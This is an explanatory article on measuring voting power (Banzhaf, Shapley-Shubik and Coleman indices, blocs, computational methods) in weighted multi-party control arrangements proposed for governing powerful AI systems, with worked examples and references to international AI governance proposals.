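# Measuring real influence in weighted multi-party control over powerful AI systems

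## Shared control of AI and the gap between votes and influence

Shared control of AI is an arrangement in which several parties, such as governments, companies or trustees, must reach some level of agreement before anyone can take an important step with a powerful AI system. Proposals usually give each party a number of votes, a seat on a board or a piece of a cryptographic key, and then set how much agreement a decision needs. A party's share is a poor measure of its influence, which also depends on the rule for passing decisions and on how the remaining votes are divided. A party with 52% of the votes can have complete control, one with 49% can have no more influence than one with 1%, and one with a small share can hold a veto. Since the 1940s, researchers in several fields have developed a theory of voting power to calculate how influence differs from vote share.

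### Why share control at all

Proposals for shared control of AI usually start from the fear that one state, firm or person could end up in sole command of the most capable AI. One of the more concrete responses is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It proposes that a group of mostly democratic governments together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. One aim is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, the still more capable AI that might follow, because that control could lead to a world dictatorship. Forethought expects a coalition to be safer than a lone democracy because each member will fear domination by the others and insist on checks. It adds that few leaders of democracies want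 to become autocrats, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

People outside think tanks share this worry. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats from advanced AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clement Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, warned the same meeting about the gap between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He called for more open-source AI, which spreads the technology instead of putting it under a joint vote.

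Legitimacy also matters, because decisions about such systems would affect people who had no part in building them. Forethought considers a multinational project more legitimate than an American one but less legitimate than one led by the UN. It still prefers the smaller multinational group to a UN-led project, which it considers less feasible and more exposed to deadlock in the Security Council.

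Some safety decisions are also too large for one actor to make alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence until developers can make it safe. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figures. A country that wants to slow down needs its rivals to slow down too, and they all then need a way to decide together when to start again.

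Forethought lists several drawbacks of shared control. Bureaucracy could let a competitor pull ahead, or lead to blunders that end with AI systems taking over. More participants make secrets harder to keep. A single international project would also centralise development more than regulated private companies would, which could invite abuse of power. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes to their agreement, for the sake of speed. Any joint body will have some of these drawbacks, but it protects against domination only if influence is really divided. If one member of a nine-country project decided everything, the project would still be slow and leak secrets, and the other eight would have no check on that member.

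No treaty yet gives several states a joint vote on whether a developer may train or release a frontier model. Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November, the US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington planned to press the G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies.

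### What the parties would decide, and how

Much of the debate concerns model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers, set by automated training, that determine how an AI system behaves. Model weights are unrelated to voting weight, the number or share of votes a party holds.

The first decision is whether to train a system. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Forethought would have members seek the project's approval only for runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a threshold a thousand times higher than the ban. Once a model exists, somebody must decide whether to deploy it. Releasing the model weights is a larger step, because anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

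The parties might also set the principles that govern a model's behaviour, which developers write down in a document often called a model spec. For example, Forethought suggests a constraint against the AI being loyal to any single country or person. The parties might also need to shut a system down, perhaps within minutes, which would leave little time to meet.

Control over these decisions takes three forms. The most familiar is a vote in an international body. One well-studied case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) describes the IMF's voting rules. Each of the 191 members gets the same number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its financial quota. Decisions of the Board of Governors usually need 50% of the votes, and some important ones need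 85%.

Control of a company is divided through board seats and shares. Directors generally have one vote each, so who can appoint and remove them matters more. Shareholders vote according to the shares they own, but a company can issue classes of shares with unequal rights, as Anthropic has done.

Split keys are the least familiar form of shared control. Cryptographers can divide a key among nine holders so that any six can unlock a file together but five cannot. A project could lock its model weights this way, or the command that shuts down a data centre. This is the same rule as a vote that needs six of nine members to pass, but encryption enforces it. A government might ignore a vote it lost, but it could not open the file without enough pieces of the key.

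A proposal can give the same country a large share of one form of control and a small share of another. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, named after the international satellite organisation, would give the United States 52% of the votes but only one of nine places among the holders of the encrypted model weights. Whether the United States controls the project would then depend on whether a decision has to go through the vote or the weight holders.

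### The basic vocabulary

A voting rule of this kind gives each party a weight, which is the number or share of votes it holds. It also sets a threshold, which is the total weight or number of parties needed to pass a decision. A set of parties that can reach the threshold on its own is called a winning coalition.

A party is pivotal when changing its vote would change the outcome. Nearly all measures of voting power are based on this idea. A vote that makes no difference to the outcome gives the party no influence over it, however much weight the vote carries. Whether a party is pivotal depends on how the others vote, so it can change from one decision to the next.

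Some parties, however, have the same role in every vote. A dictator determines the outcome whatever the others do. A veto player can block any proposal but may need allies to pass one. A powerless member is never pivotal, however the others vote. Every other party is pivotal in some situations and irrelevant in others.

Suppose that three parties hold 52%, 30% and 18% of the votes. Their weights stay fixed, and only the threshold changes.

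| Votes needed | Smallest winning coalitions | 52% party | 30% party | 18% party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | The 52% party alone | Dictator | Powerless | Powerless |
| Two-thirds | The 52% party with either of the others | Veto player | Sometimes pivotal | Sometimes pivotal |
| 75% | The 52% and 30% parties | Veto player | Veto player | Powerless |
| 85% | All three | Veto player | Veto player | Veto player |

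As the threshold rises, the smallest party goes from powerless to useful, back to powerless, and finally to holding a veto, even though its share of the votes stays the same. At the two-thirds threshold, its 18% gives it as much influence as the other party's 30%, because the largest party needs one partner and either will do. A more extreme example is a split of 50%, 49% and 1% when a decision needs more than half the votes. The party with 50% needs one ally, and the other two together fall just short of a majority, so the party with 49% has no more influence than the party with 1%.

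A member can also be powerless when no one holds a majority. Petróczy cites what is probably the most famous case, Luxembourg in the Council of the European Communities, the EU's forerunner, between 1958 and 1972. Luxembourg had one vote, the other five members had two or four each, and the threshold was twelve. The others' votes therefore always added up to an even number, never the eleven at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference. For fifteen years, Luxembourg could not affect any result decided by this rule.

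A high threshold lets a member with a modest share of the votes veto decisions. When an IMF decision requires 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% can block it, and only the United States has a share that large.

In the technical literature, "quota" means the threshold, but at the IMF it means a country's financial contribution. The IMF also uses "voting power" for what theorists would call weight, so readers can easily mistake a country's official voting power for a measure of its influence.

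To assess a scheme for shared control, we need to know who can make things happen under its rules, who can stop them, and who can do neither. The power to act and the power to block should be considered separately. In the table's last row, every party can stop everything but none can achieve anything alone, whereas the dictator in the first row can do both. For AI, it also matters what the parties are voting on. A party with a veto can keep a doubtful model out of use if deployment needs general agreement, but it can also keep a dangerous model running if shutdown needs general agreement.

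### Four kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory gives the most certain and most general answers. A theorem about a voting rule applies to any body that uses that rule, whether it governs loans or AI, and requires no data about the members. The results can also be surprising. Petróczy recounts a 1978 proof by Fischer and Schotter that, in a body with at least seven voters, a party can gain power even though a redistribution of votes reduces its weight.

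Theory does not settle which measure of power to use. Petróczy gives an example in which one voter holds 20% of the votes, 300 small voters share the rest equally, and the threshold is 50%. The large voter has 99.9% of the power under one standard index and about 25% under another. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how coalitions form, so quoting a single figure means choosing one of those assumptions.

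An analyst can calculate members' power from an institution's written rules, using only the voting weights and the threshold. This works even for a draft treaty that nobody has signed, so it is especially useful for AI bodies that do not exist yet. Fischer and Schotter had proved that a member can, paradoxically, lose voting weight and gain power, and Dreyer and Schotter found in 1980 that a proposed change to the IMF's rules would have this effect on 38 countries. Petróczy calculated power for the IMF's current membership at every threshold from 50% to 87% and found that members' power comes closest to their weight at 58% or 59%.

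Power calculated this way is called a priori power because it depends only on the rules. It leaves out what the parties want, who their allies are and who decides what comes to a vote. It is a reasonable way to judge a constitution meant to outlast today's alliances, but it may be badly wrong as a forecast of next month's meeting.

Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to the power that the theory assigns them. Researchers give volunteers different numbers of votes, let them bargain over a sum of money, and record how they divide it. The researchers control what everyone wants, and they can change the weights without changing which coalitions win. If the volunteer with more votes then gets more money, the extra cannot come from an ability to form winning coalitions that the others lack. People may instead treat a large number of votes as a claim to a large share. The setting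 is a weakness, because volunteers who bargain for an hour over small sums have no armies or trade policies and seldom have to deal with each other again.

Institutional records of votes, budgets and loans involve real stakes, which laboratory experiments lack. If calculated voting power matters, members with more of it should tend to benefit more from these decisions. But heavily weighted members are often also rich and well connected, so a loan to a large member's ally could result from the member's votes or from pressure outside the formal process. The influence of vetoes is even harder to observe, since sponsors seldom bring forward proposals they know will fail. No international body has yet voted on the training or release of a frontier model, so the records have to come from other fields, such as lending and European budgets.

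## How voting power is calculated

To calculate voting power, theorists first work out which coalitions can pass a decision, then count how often each party makes the difference between a coalition winning and losing. The main measures all start from this count but differ in how much importance they give each coalition, which can change the result a great deal.

### The simple voting game

The basic model, called a simple voting game, has a set N of n parties and a function v. Each party votes yes or no on a proposal. A coalition S is winning, with v(S) = 1, if its members can pass the proposal by all voting yes. Otherwise S is losing, and v(S) = 0. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the usual conditions: the proposal fails if nobody supports it, it passes if everybody does, and extra supporters never turn a winning coalition into a losing one.

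In a weighted voting game, each party i also has a weight w<sub>i</sub>, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the threshold q. Some voting rules can't be expressed with a single set of weights. For example, *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) treats the rule by which member governments vote in the EU Council as a combination of three weighted games. The measures below also apply to these rules, because they depend only on which coalitions win.

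Take the earlier split of 50, 49 and 1, and suppose that the three parties, A, B and C, form an AI oversight body in which a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The three can vote in eight ways:

| Voting yes | Votes | Outcome | Pivotal parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | Fails | None |
| A | 50 | Fails | B and C |
| B | 49 | Fails | A |
| C | 1 | Fails | A |
| A and B | 99 | Passes | A and B |
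| A and C | 51 | Passes | A and C |
| B and C | 50 | Fails | A |
| A, B and C | 100 | Passes | A |

A is pivotal in six of the eight rows, and B and C are each pivotal in two. The winning coalitions would be exactly the same if A had two votes, B and C had one each, and a proposal needed three votes to pass.

### The Banzhaf measure and index

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first mathematical measure of voting power in 1946, soon after the founding of the United Nations. He wanted to know how nations of different sizes could share votes fairly in a world assembly. Felsenthal and Machover recount in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) how later researchers overlooked his work. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, came up with much the same idea in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in American legislatures.

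The measure that now bears Banzhaf's name starts from the number of swings. A swing for party i is a coalition of other parties that loses without i and wins with it. If s<sub>i</sub> is the number of swings, then

Banzhaf measure of i = s<sub>i</sub> / 2<sup>n−1</sup>

The denominator is the number of ways the other n − 1 parties can vote. A's partners in the oversight body can vote in four ways, and A is pivotal in three of them: when only B votes yes, when only C does, and when both do. A's Banzhaf measure is therefore 3/4, or 75%. B is pivotal only when A votes yes and C votes no, so its measure is 25%, and C's is also 25% by the same reasoning.

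These scores add up to 125%, because two parties can be pivotal in the same vote. The Banzhaf index rescales them to add up to 100%:

Banzhaf index of i = Banzhaf measure of i / sum of all parties' Banzhaf measures

The result is 60% for A and 20% each for B and C.

The unscaled measure is the probability that party i's vote decides the outcome if every other party votes by tossing a fair coin. Penrose also showed that if everyone votes this way, a party's chance of getting the outcome it voted for is one half plus half its Banzhaf measure. Even a party with no power would therefore get its way half the time, by luck. In the oversight body, the chance is 87.5% for A and 62.5% for B and C.

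The calculation treats each vote as a coin toss, although governments don't vote that way. *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule* (Leech, 2002) defends this assumption as a way of describing members' rights, since each member is free to vote either way. Penrose defended it on more practical grounds, arguing that outsiders can rarely predict a representative's future decisions, so votes look more random to them than to the voter.

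### The Shapley-Shubik index

The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik took a different approach. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), they warned that a voting system can contain a bias its designers neither intended nor suspected. Their index rests on a picture of parties joining a coalition one at a time. At some point a new arrival brings the coalition up to the threshold, and that party gets the credit. The index is the share of all possible orders in which this happens to party i:

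Shapley-Shubik index of i = number of orders in which i is pivotal / n!

The denominator, n! (n factorial), is the number of ways to order n parties, so three parties have six possible orders. When A comes first, its 50 votes are not enough and the second party supplies the rest, so B is pivotal in the order ABC and C in ACB. In the other four orders (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), the coalition doesn't have enough votes until A joins, so A is pivotal. A's index is therefore 4/6, or about 67%, and B and C each get 1/6, or about 17%.

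An analyst can also calculate the index from swings, without listing orders. A swing in which i joins a coalition of k other parties counts for

k! × (n − k − 1)! / n!

because the k parties can arrive before i in k! different orders and the rest can arrive after it in (n − k − 1)! orders. A's swings with B alone and with C alone count for 1/6 each, while its swing with both counts for 1/3. The Banzhaf measure gives all three the same importance.

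The formula gives more weight to swings in very small or very large coalitions. Napel calculates that in a body of five parties, a swing counts for 1/30 when a party joins two others to form a winning coalition, and for 1/5 when it wins alone.

### Coleman's three measures

Neither index separates the power to stop decisions from the power to bring them about. The American sociologist James Coleman made that distinction in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which he published in its final form in 1971. His first measure describes the whole body. If W is the number of winning coalitions, then

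Power to act = W / 2<sup>n</sup>

This is the share of all possible votes that pass. Coleman's other two measures describe individual members:

Power to block of i = s<sub>i</sub> / W

Power to initiate of i = s<sub>i</sub> / (2<sup>n</sup> − W)

The power to block is the share of passing votes that party i could defeat by switching to no. The power to initiate is the share of failing votes that party i could rescue by switching to yes.

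In the table of eight votes, three pass and five fail, so the body's power to act is 3/8, or 37.5%. A is pivotal in all three votes that pass, so its power to block is 100%. It is also pivotal in three of the five that fail, so its power to initiate is 60%. B and C can each block one of the three passing votes and make one of the five failing votes pass.

Leech shows that a party's Banzhaf measure equals twice its power to block multiplied by the body's power to act. It is also the harmonic mean of the party's power to block and power to initiate, a kind of average that lies closer to the smaller number. For A, the harmonic mean of 100% and 60% is 75%. The three numbers are equal when half of all possible combinations of votes pass a proposal, as in an ordinary majority vote without ties. At higher thresholds they differ, and the Banzhaf measure alone doesn't show by how much.

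### The same votes at four thresholds

A small change in the threshold can matter more than a large difference in votes. In this table, each set of three percentages refers to A, B and C in that order.

| Votes needed | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index | Power to act | Power to block | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 / 25 / 25 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 67 / 17 / 17 | 62.5 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 100 / 33 / 33 |
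| 51 | 75 / 25 / 25 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 67 / 17 / 17 | 37.5 | 100 / 33 / 33 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 52 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 25 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 33 / 33 / 0 |
| 100 | 25 / 25 / 25 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 12.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 14 / 14 / 14 |

If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, A and C together no longer have enough votes. C becomes powerless, and B, which had as much power as C, now has as much as A. Each party's power then stays the same until the threshold reaches 100, when everyone has a veto.

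The first two rows have identical Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik scores, although the rules work differently. At a threshold of 50, A can pass any proposal alone, including one to release a dangerous model, but B and C can also pass one together against A's wishes. At 51, A can block any proposal but needs a partner to pass one. A treaty could create this difference by requiring "at least half" of the votes instead of "more than half", and only Coleman's measures would show it.

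A is not a dictator at any of these thresholds, not even at 50, because B and C also have 50 votes between them. If one vote moved from B to A, making the split 51, 48 and 1, A would be a dictator at a threshold of 51.

Many theorists exclude thresholds of half or less, because two opposing groups could then both win. Leech calls this exclusion "little more than a bad habit", since some decisions can sensibly require only a few votes. He cites Coleman's example of a fire alarm that any member can set off. With nine members, 511 of the 512 possible combinations of votes would raise the alarm. Each member's power to initiate would be 100%, and their power to block would be 1/511. If the alarm needed all nine members, these figures would be reversed, and only one of the 512 combinations would raise it. A low threshold works for an alarm or an emergency pause because the body does not need to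 choose between two conflicting instructions. It would be a poor rule for setting a policy that another group could immediately reverse.

### What the rescaled index hides

The Banzhaf index gives each party's share of a total that can change, so a party's index can rise even when its own power does not. In the oversight body, raising the threshold from 51 to 100 increases the index of B and C from 20% to 33% each, although each is still pivotal in a quarter of the possible combinations of the others' votes. Their shares grow only because A becomes pivotal in 25% of combinations instead of 75%. The same change reduces the body's power to act from 37.5% to 12.5%.

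Felsenthal and Machover give an example in which a member's absolute power rises while its share of power falls. Three members have one vote each, a fourth has none, and a proposal needs three votes. Each voting member is pivotal only when the other two both vote yes, so its Banzhaf measure is 1/4 and its index is 1/3. If the fourth member gets a vote and the threshold stays at three, each original member's Banzhaf measure rises to 3/8, because exactly two of the other three members vote yes in three of the eight possible combinations. Its index falls to 1/4, because four members now share the total equally. An original member that looked only at the index would oppose a change that gives it more influence over outcomes.

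Felsenthal and Machover admit that they once mistakenly compared a party's Banzhaf index under two different rules as if total voting power were fixed. The index is adequate for comparing members under one rule. The unscaled measure and the power to act are safer for comparing two rules, such as two drafts of a treaty.

Members' scores on the Shapley-Shubik index always add up to 100%, so the index has no unscaled version. When all members have equal votes, each member's score is the same under majority rule as under unanimity, even though unanimity makes decisions much harder to pass.

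### Influence over outcomes or a share of the prize

The two standard indices often give similar results. Napel compares them for a body with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a threshold of 51. The Banzhaf index is 44% for the largest party, 20% for the next and 12% for each of the others, while the Shapley-Shubik index is 45%, 20% and just under 12%. The two indices rank the parties in the same order in any weighted voting game.

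The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can differ sharply because they make different assumptions about how parties' votes are related. The Banzhaf measure treats the votes as independent tosses of fair coins. The mathematician Philip Straffin derived the Shapley-Shubik index by assuming that each proposal has its own level of appeal, p, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that every party votes yes with probability p. Some proposals are therefore popular with almost everyone and others with almost no one, whereas coin tosses in a large body nearly always produce a close split.

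In the oversight body with a threshold of 51, B is pivotal when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). Averaged over all values of p, this probability is 1/6, which is B's Shapley-Shubik index. If p is fixed at 1/2, the probability is 1/4, which is B's Banzhaf measure. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) similarly links the two indices through a single measure of bargaining power, which yields the Banzhaf index if all combinations of preferences are equally likely and the Shapley-Shubik index if all coalition sizes are equally likely.

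In Petróczy's example, one voter has 20% of the votes, 300 small voters share the rest, and the threshold is 50%. If the small voters toss coins, about half of them vote yes, giving the proposal around 40% of the total vote. The large voter can then almost always decide the outcome, so its Banzhaf index is 99.9%. The Shapley-Shubik index instead assumes that the appeal of proposals varies, and with it the probability p that each small voter votes yes. The large voter then decides the outcome only when the small voters contribute between 30% and 50% of the total vote. That happens when p is between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of its range, so the index is about 25%.

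Felsenthal and Machover trace the disagreement to two ideas of power. I-power is a party's influence over whether the body adopts or rejects a proposal. P-power is a party's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning coalition divides among its members. They connect Banzhaf's and Coleman's work with I-power, and Shapley and Shubik's original approach with P-power. Straffin's method makes the Shapley-Shubik index a measure of influence too, but they object that the method assumes voters behave like clones of one another.

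A vote on whether an AI model is safe enough to release mainly involves I-power, because a disaster would also harm members who voted against release, and the winners have no fixed prize to share. The Banzhaf measure and Coleman's measures are the natural choice for such decisions. Dividing a joint project's profits or computing time is closer to P-power, because one member's gain is another's loss and a winning coalition can keep the proceeds. The Shapley-Shubik index suits this case better.

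Besides the Shapley-Shubik index, game theorists use the nucleolus, which divides a prize so that the most dissatisfied coalition has as little to complain about as possible. In the oversight body with a threshold of 51, the Shapley-Shubik index gives B and C a third of the prize between them, while the nucleolus gives A all of it. This is because if A offered either of them anything, A and the other could agree to split that amount between themselves. Which division is more realistic depends on whether B and C can resist undercutting each other.

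Real decisions may mix the two kinds of power. A government might support a doubtful release in return for more computing time, which makes the safety vote part of a bargain over a prize. Members may also have to choose a number, such as the largest training run they will allow without approval. Napel shows that if the parties' preferred values are random and a simple majority decides, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each party's chance of getting exactly the value it wants. Analysts should therefore consider what an AI body will vote on before choosing an index, and use both indices if its members are likely to trade votes for resources.

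Mathematical axioms do not settle the choice either. According to Napel, both measures treat parties in identical positions alike, give powerless members nothing and satisfy the same consistency condition when rules are combined. They differ in the remaining axiom, which requires the Shapley-Shubik index to add up to 100% but makes the total of the Banzhaf measures depend on the number of swings. A fixed total fits the division of a prize, but influence has no obvious fixed total.

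### Newer measures

When the voting threshold is high, the Banzhaf measure compares members using events that would practically never happen. If 100 members have one vote each and 85 must agree, a member is pivotal only when exactly 84 of the other 99 vote yes. If each of them votes by flipping a fair coin, the chance of this is about one in three trillion.

Matching voting power to population can give one town a veto, as De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues found in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*. They studied Ontario County, New York, where towns of different sizes have weighted votes on the county board. New York's highest court ruled in 1967 that counties using such a system must match voting power to population and show this with computer analysis. For decisions that need three-quarters of the votes, the researchers searched for weights that would make each town's Banzhaf index match its share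 of the population. The best weights they found gave the town of Victor, with 14.1% of the population, 26.5% of the votes, enough to block any of these decisions alone. The Banzhaf index matched its target, but few residents of the other towns would have considered the result fair.

Their solution, the adaptive Banzhaf index, assumes that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the threshold. In the example of 100 members, that probability is 85%, and the chance of being pivotal rises to about 11%. They prove that, under mild conditions, the ratio between two members' power approaches the ratio between their weights as the body grows and each member's weight shrinks. The ordinary Banzhaf index lacks this property at high thresholds. In simulations, *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) found that the property held for the ordinary Banzhaf index at a threshold of 50% but not at the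 other thresholds tested. It held for the Shapley-Shubik index at every threshold short of 100%.

The adaptive index is most useful when the threshold is already fixed and the designers have to choose weights. It is less suitable for choosing the threshold, because it assumes that members are more likely to vote yes when the threshold is higher. Under that assumption, a body of 100 equal members would pass roughly half its proposals whether it needed 51 votes or 85, which hides the main drawback of a high threshold, that fewer proposals pass. The method also does not rule out unfair vetoes. De Raaij and colleagues show that, for any threshold above half, it would give a veto to a member with a tiny population in some carefully constructed bodies.

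Other measures count only minimal winning coalitions, which stop winning if any member leaves. One such measure, the Holler-Packel index, gives a party a point for each minimal winning coalition it belongs to and then rescales the scores to total 100%. In Napel's body with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, the party with weight 20 belongs to two of these coalitions and scores 13%, while each party with weight 15 belongs to three and scores 20%. Felsenthal and Machover regard such results as a reason to reject this kind of index. The party with weight 20 can do anything with its votes that a party with weight 15 can, so the index is a poor guide to influence.

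*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) measures how concentrated power is across a whole body, adapting a method that economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. One version sums the squares of the parties' Shapley-Shubik indices. The oversight body scores 0.5 both at a threshold of 51, when A has two-thirds of the power, and at 52, when A and B have half each. A single concentration score can therefore stay the same despite a change that matters a great deal to the members.

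Researchers have also extended the standard measures to more complicated structures. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) accounts for parties that have already formed blocs. In corporate ownership, one company may control another through a chain of shareholdings. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that combine the chance of being pivotal with how influence passes along these chains.

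### Doing the calculation

The most direct method is enumeration, in which a computer checks every coalition and counts the swings. A body with nine members has 512 coalitions, and one with 30 has about a billion, which an ordinary computer can handle. Each extra member doubles the number of coalitions. A body with 193 members, the size of the UN General Assembly, has more than 10<sup>57</sup>, far too many to check.

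Generating functions avoid most of this work by counting all coalitions with the same total weight together. For each party, the analyst writes a factor of 1 + x<sup>w</sup>, where w is the party's weight, and multiplies the factors. The 1 stands for leaving the party out and x<sup>w</sup> for including it. To find A's swings in the oversight body, one multiplies the factors for B and C:

(1 + x<sup>49</sup>)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x<sup>49</sup> + x<sup>50</sup>

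Each exponent of x is a possible vote total for a coalition of the other parties, and its coefficient is the number of coalitions with that total. A, with 50 votes, is pivotal when the others in the coalition have between 1 and 50 votes. Three terms fall in this range, so A has three swings, as in the table. The Shapley-Shubik index needs a second variable to record the number of parties in each coalition, because it weights coalitions differently depending on their size.

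In *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, Kakimura and Terai (2025) use the fast Fourier transform, a standard way to speed up such multiplications. For n members and a threshold of q votes, the best earlier methods found every member's Banzhaf score in a number of steps roughly proportional to n × q. The new method reduces this to roughly n + q log q. With 200 members and a threshold of a million votes, that is about 20 million steps instead of 200 million, ignoring constant factors. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the number of steps falls from about n<sup>2</sup> × q to n × q log q, which is also about a tenfold reduction in this example.

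Both methods become slow when the threshold is very large, as it can be in a company with billions of shares. Rounding the weights makes the calculation faster, but it can change the result when a coalition is close to the threshold. For example, rounding the weights of 50, 49 and 1 to the nearest ten would give 50, 50 and 0, and C would lose all its power.

If the body has several levels, the analyst can work through them one at a time. Suppose B's vote in the oversight body depends on a majority of its own three-person committee. Each committee member is pivotal within the committee half the time, and B is pivotal in the larger body a quarter of the time, so the member's Banzhaf measure is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. This multiplication works because the committee is equally likely to vote yes or no. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) provides a method for bodies in which some levels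 lean towards yes or no, which is slower than multiplying but much faster than checking every combination of votes.

Random sampling is the usual alternative when exact methods take too long. The computer draws thousands of random coalitions, or random orders for the Shapley-Shubik index, and records how often each party is pivotal. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for a party with a Banzhaf measure of 25% will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. Sampling coalitions works badly at very high thresholds, because the computer may never draw one in which anyone is pivotal. In the body of 100 members with a threshold of 85, it would need trillions of draws to find a few coalitions in which a given member is pivotal.

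*InfluenceNet* (2025) describes a sampling method of this kind and also uses AI models to predict the scores. It draws coalitions from all the parties and removes each party in turn. Each party is missing from half the coalitions, so its score is half the usual Banzhaf measure. Kakimura and Terai's definition also halves the measure. Rescaling removes the difference, but unscaled figures from two sources are directly comparable only if both use the same definition.

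Earlier proofs showed that computing either index exactly is among the hardest problems in #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows reasonably with the length of the input. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) builds on these proofs to show that it is also hard in general to decide which of two weighted bodies gives a party more power, even without calculating the exact amounts. Deciding whether someone could change a party's power by removing other members is harder still, according to *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025).

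These results concern the worst cases among large bodies with arbitrary weights. For an AI board with nine or even 20 members, a laptop can calculate every measure in this section exactly, and its designers can test each threshold before they agree on the rules.

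## Blocs, preferences and control of the agenda

A priori power measures leave out members' alliances, preferences and control of the agenda, and critics have attacked all three omissions. Most of the dispute concerns the EU Council, but an AI body with the same kind of rules would raise the same problems.

### Members that vote together

Suppose an AI board has seven members with one vote each, and four votes pass a proposal. Each member's Shapley-Shubik index is one-seventh, or about 14%, so any three members have 43% between them. If three members agree to always vote the same way, the board in effect has five voters, one with three votes and four with one vote each. When these five join a coalition one at a time, the bloc is pivotal unless it comes first, when it has only three votes, or last, when the other four have already passed the proposal. The bloc is therefore pivotal in three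 of the five positions, which gives it an index of 60%. Each outsider's index falls from 14% to 10%, although it still has one vote.

If the bloc decides its position by an internal majority, two of its members control three votes. These two and one outsider can then pass a proposal that the other four board members oppose.

The four outsiders can also form blocs. If all four unite, they decide every proposal. If they form two pairs, any two of the three blocs can pass a proposal, so each bloc has an index of 33%. The three members of the original bloc would then have less power than they had before anyone formed a bloc.

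Forming a bloc can also appear to reduce its members' power from the start. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, used this as one of their arguments against the indices, citing a calculation for Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal in the 15-member Council. The four countries' Banzhaf indices added up to about 32% when they voted separately, but a bloc of all four would have had only 25%. They asked why governments would form a bloc if doing so reduced their power.

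Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that these figures are shares of a total that changes when the bloc forms. The bloc's unscaled Banzhaf measure would be 35.5%, compared with a sum of 32.5% for the four countries. They added that even this sum means little, because two countries can be pivotal in the same vote.

Comparing a bloc's power with the sum of its members' separate powers can mislead, as the seven-member board shows. Each member voting separately has a Banzhaf measure of 31.25%, so three members have 93.75% in total. A bloc of three has only 87.5%, yet all three members gain from it. Each decides the bloc's internal majority vote half the time, and the bloc decides the board's vote 87.5% of the time, so each member is pivotal 43.75% of the time. This gain depends on the bloc's internal rule. If the bloc votes yes only when all three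 agree, each member decides its position only a quarter of the time and is pivotal on the board just 21.9% of the time, less than it would be alone. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) prove in *Annexations and Alliances* that a bloc can benefit all its members even if its power is below the sum of theirs, and can fail to do so even if its power is above that sum.

Annexation is a separate case, in which one shareholder buys another's shares and doesn't have to consult the seller about how to vote them, so only the buyer's power matters. The buyer's Banzhaf measure never falls, and after a single purchase it equals the sum of the two shareholders' earlier measures. The buyer's rescaled index can still fall, because the purchase may also make other shareholders pivotal more often.

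### One party under several names

A party can also split its votes between two identities instead of merging with others. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) studies what a party gains or loses by doing this. In the paper's simplest examples, three parties have two votes each, and one of them splits into two identities with one vote each. The table gives that party's combined share of power.

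| Votes needed | Before the split, either index | After, Shapley-Shubik index | After, Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
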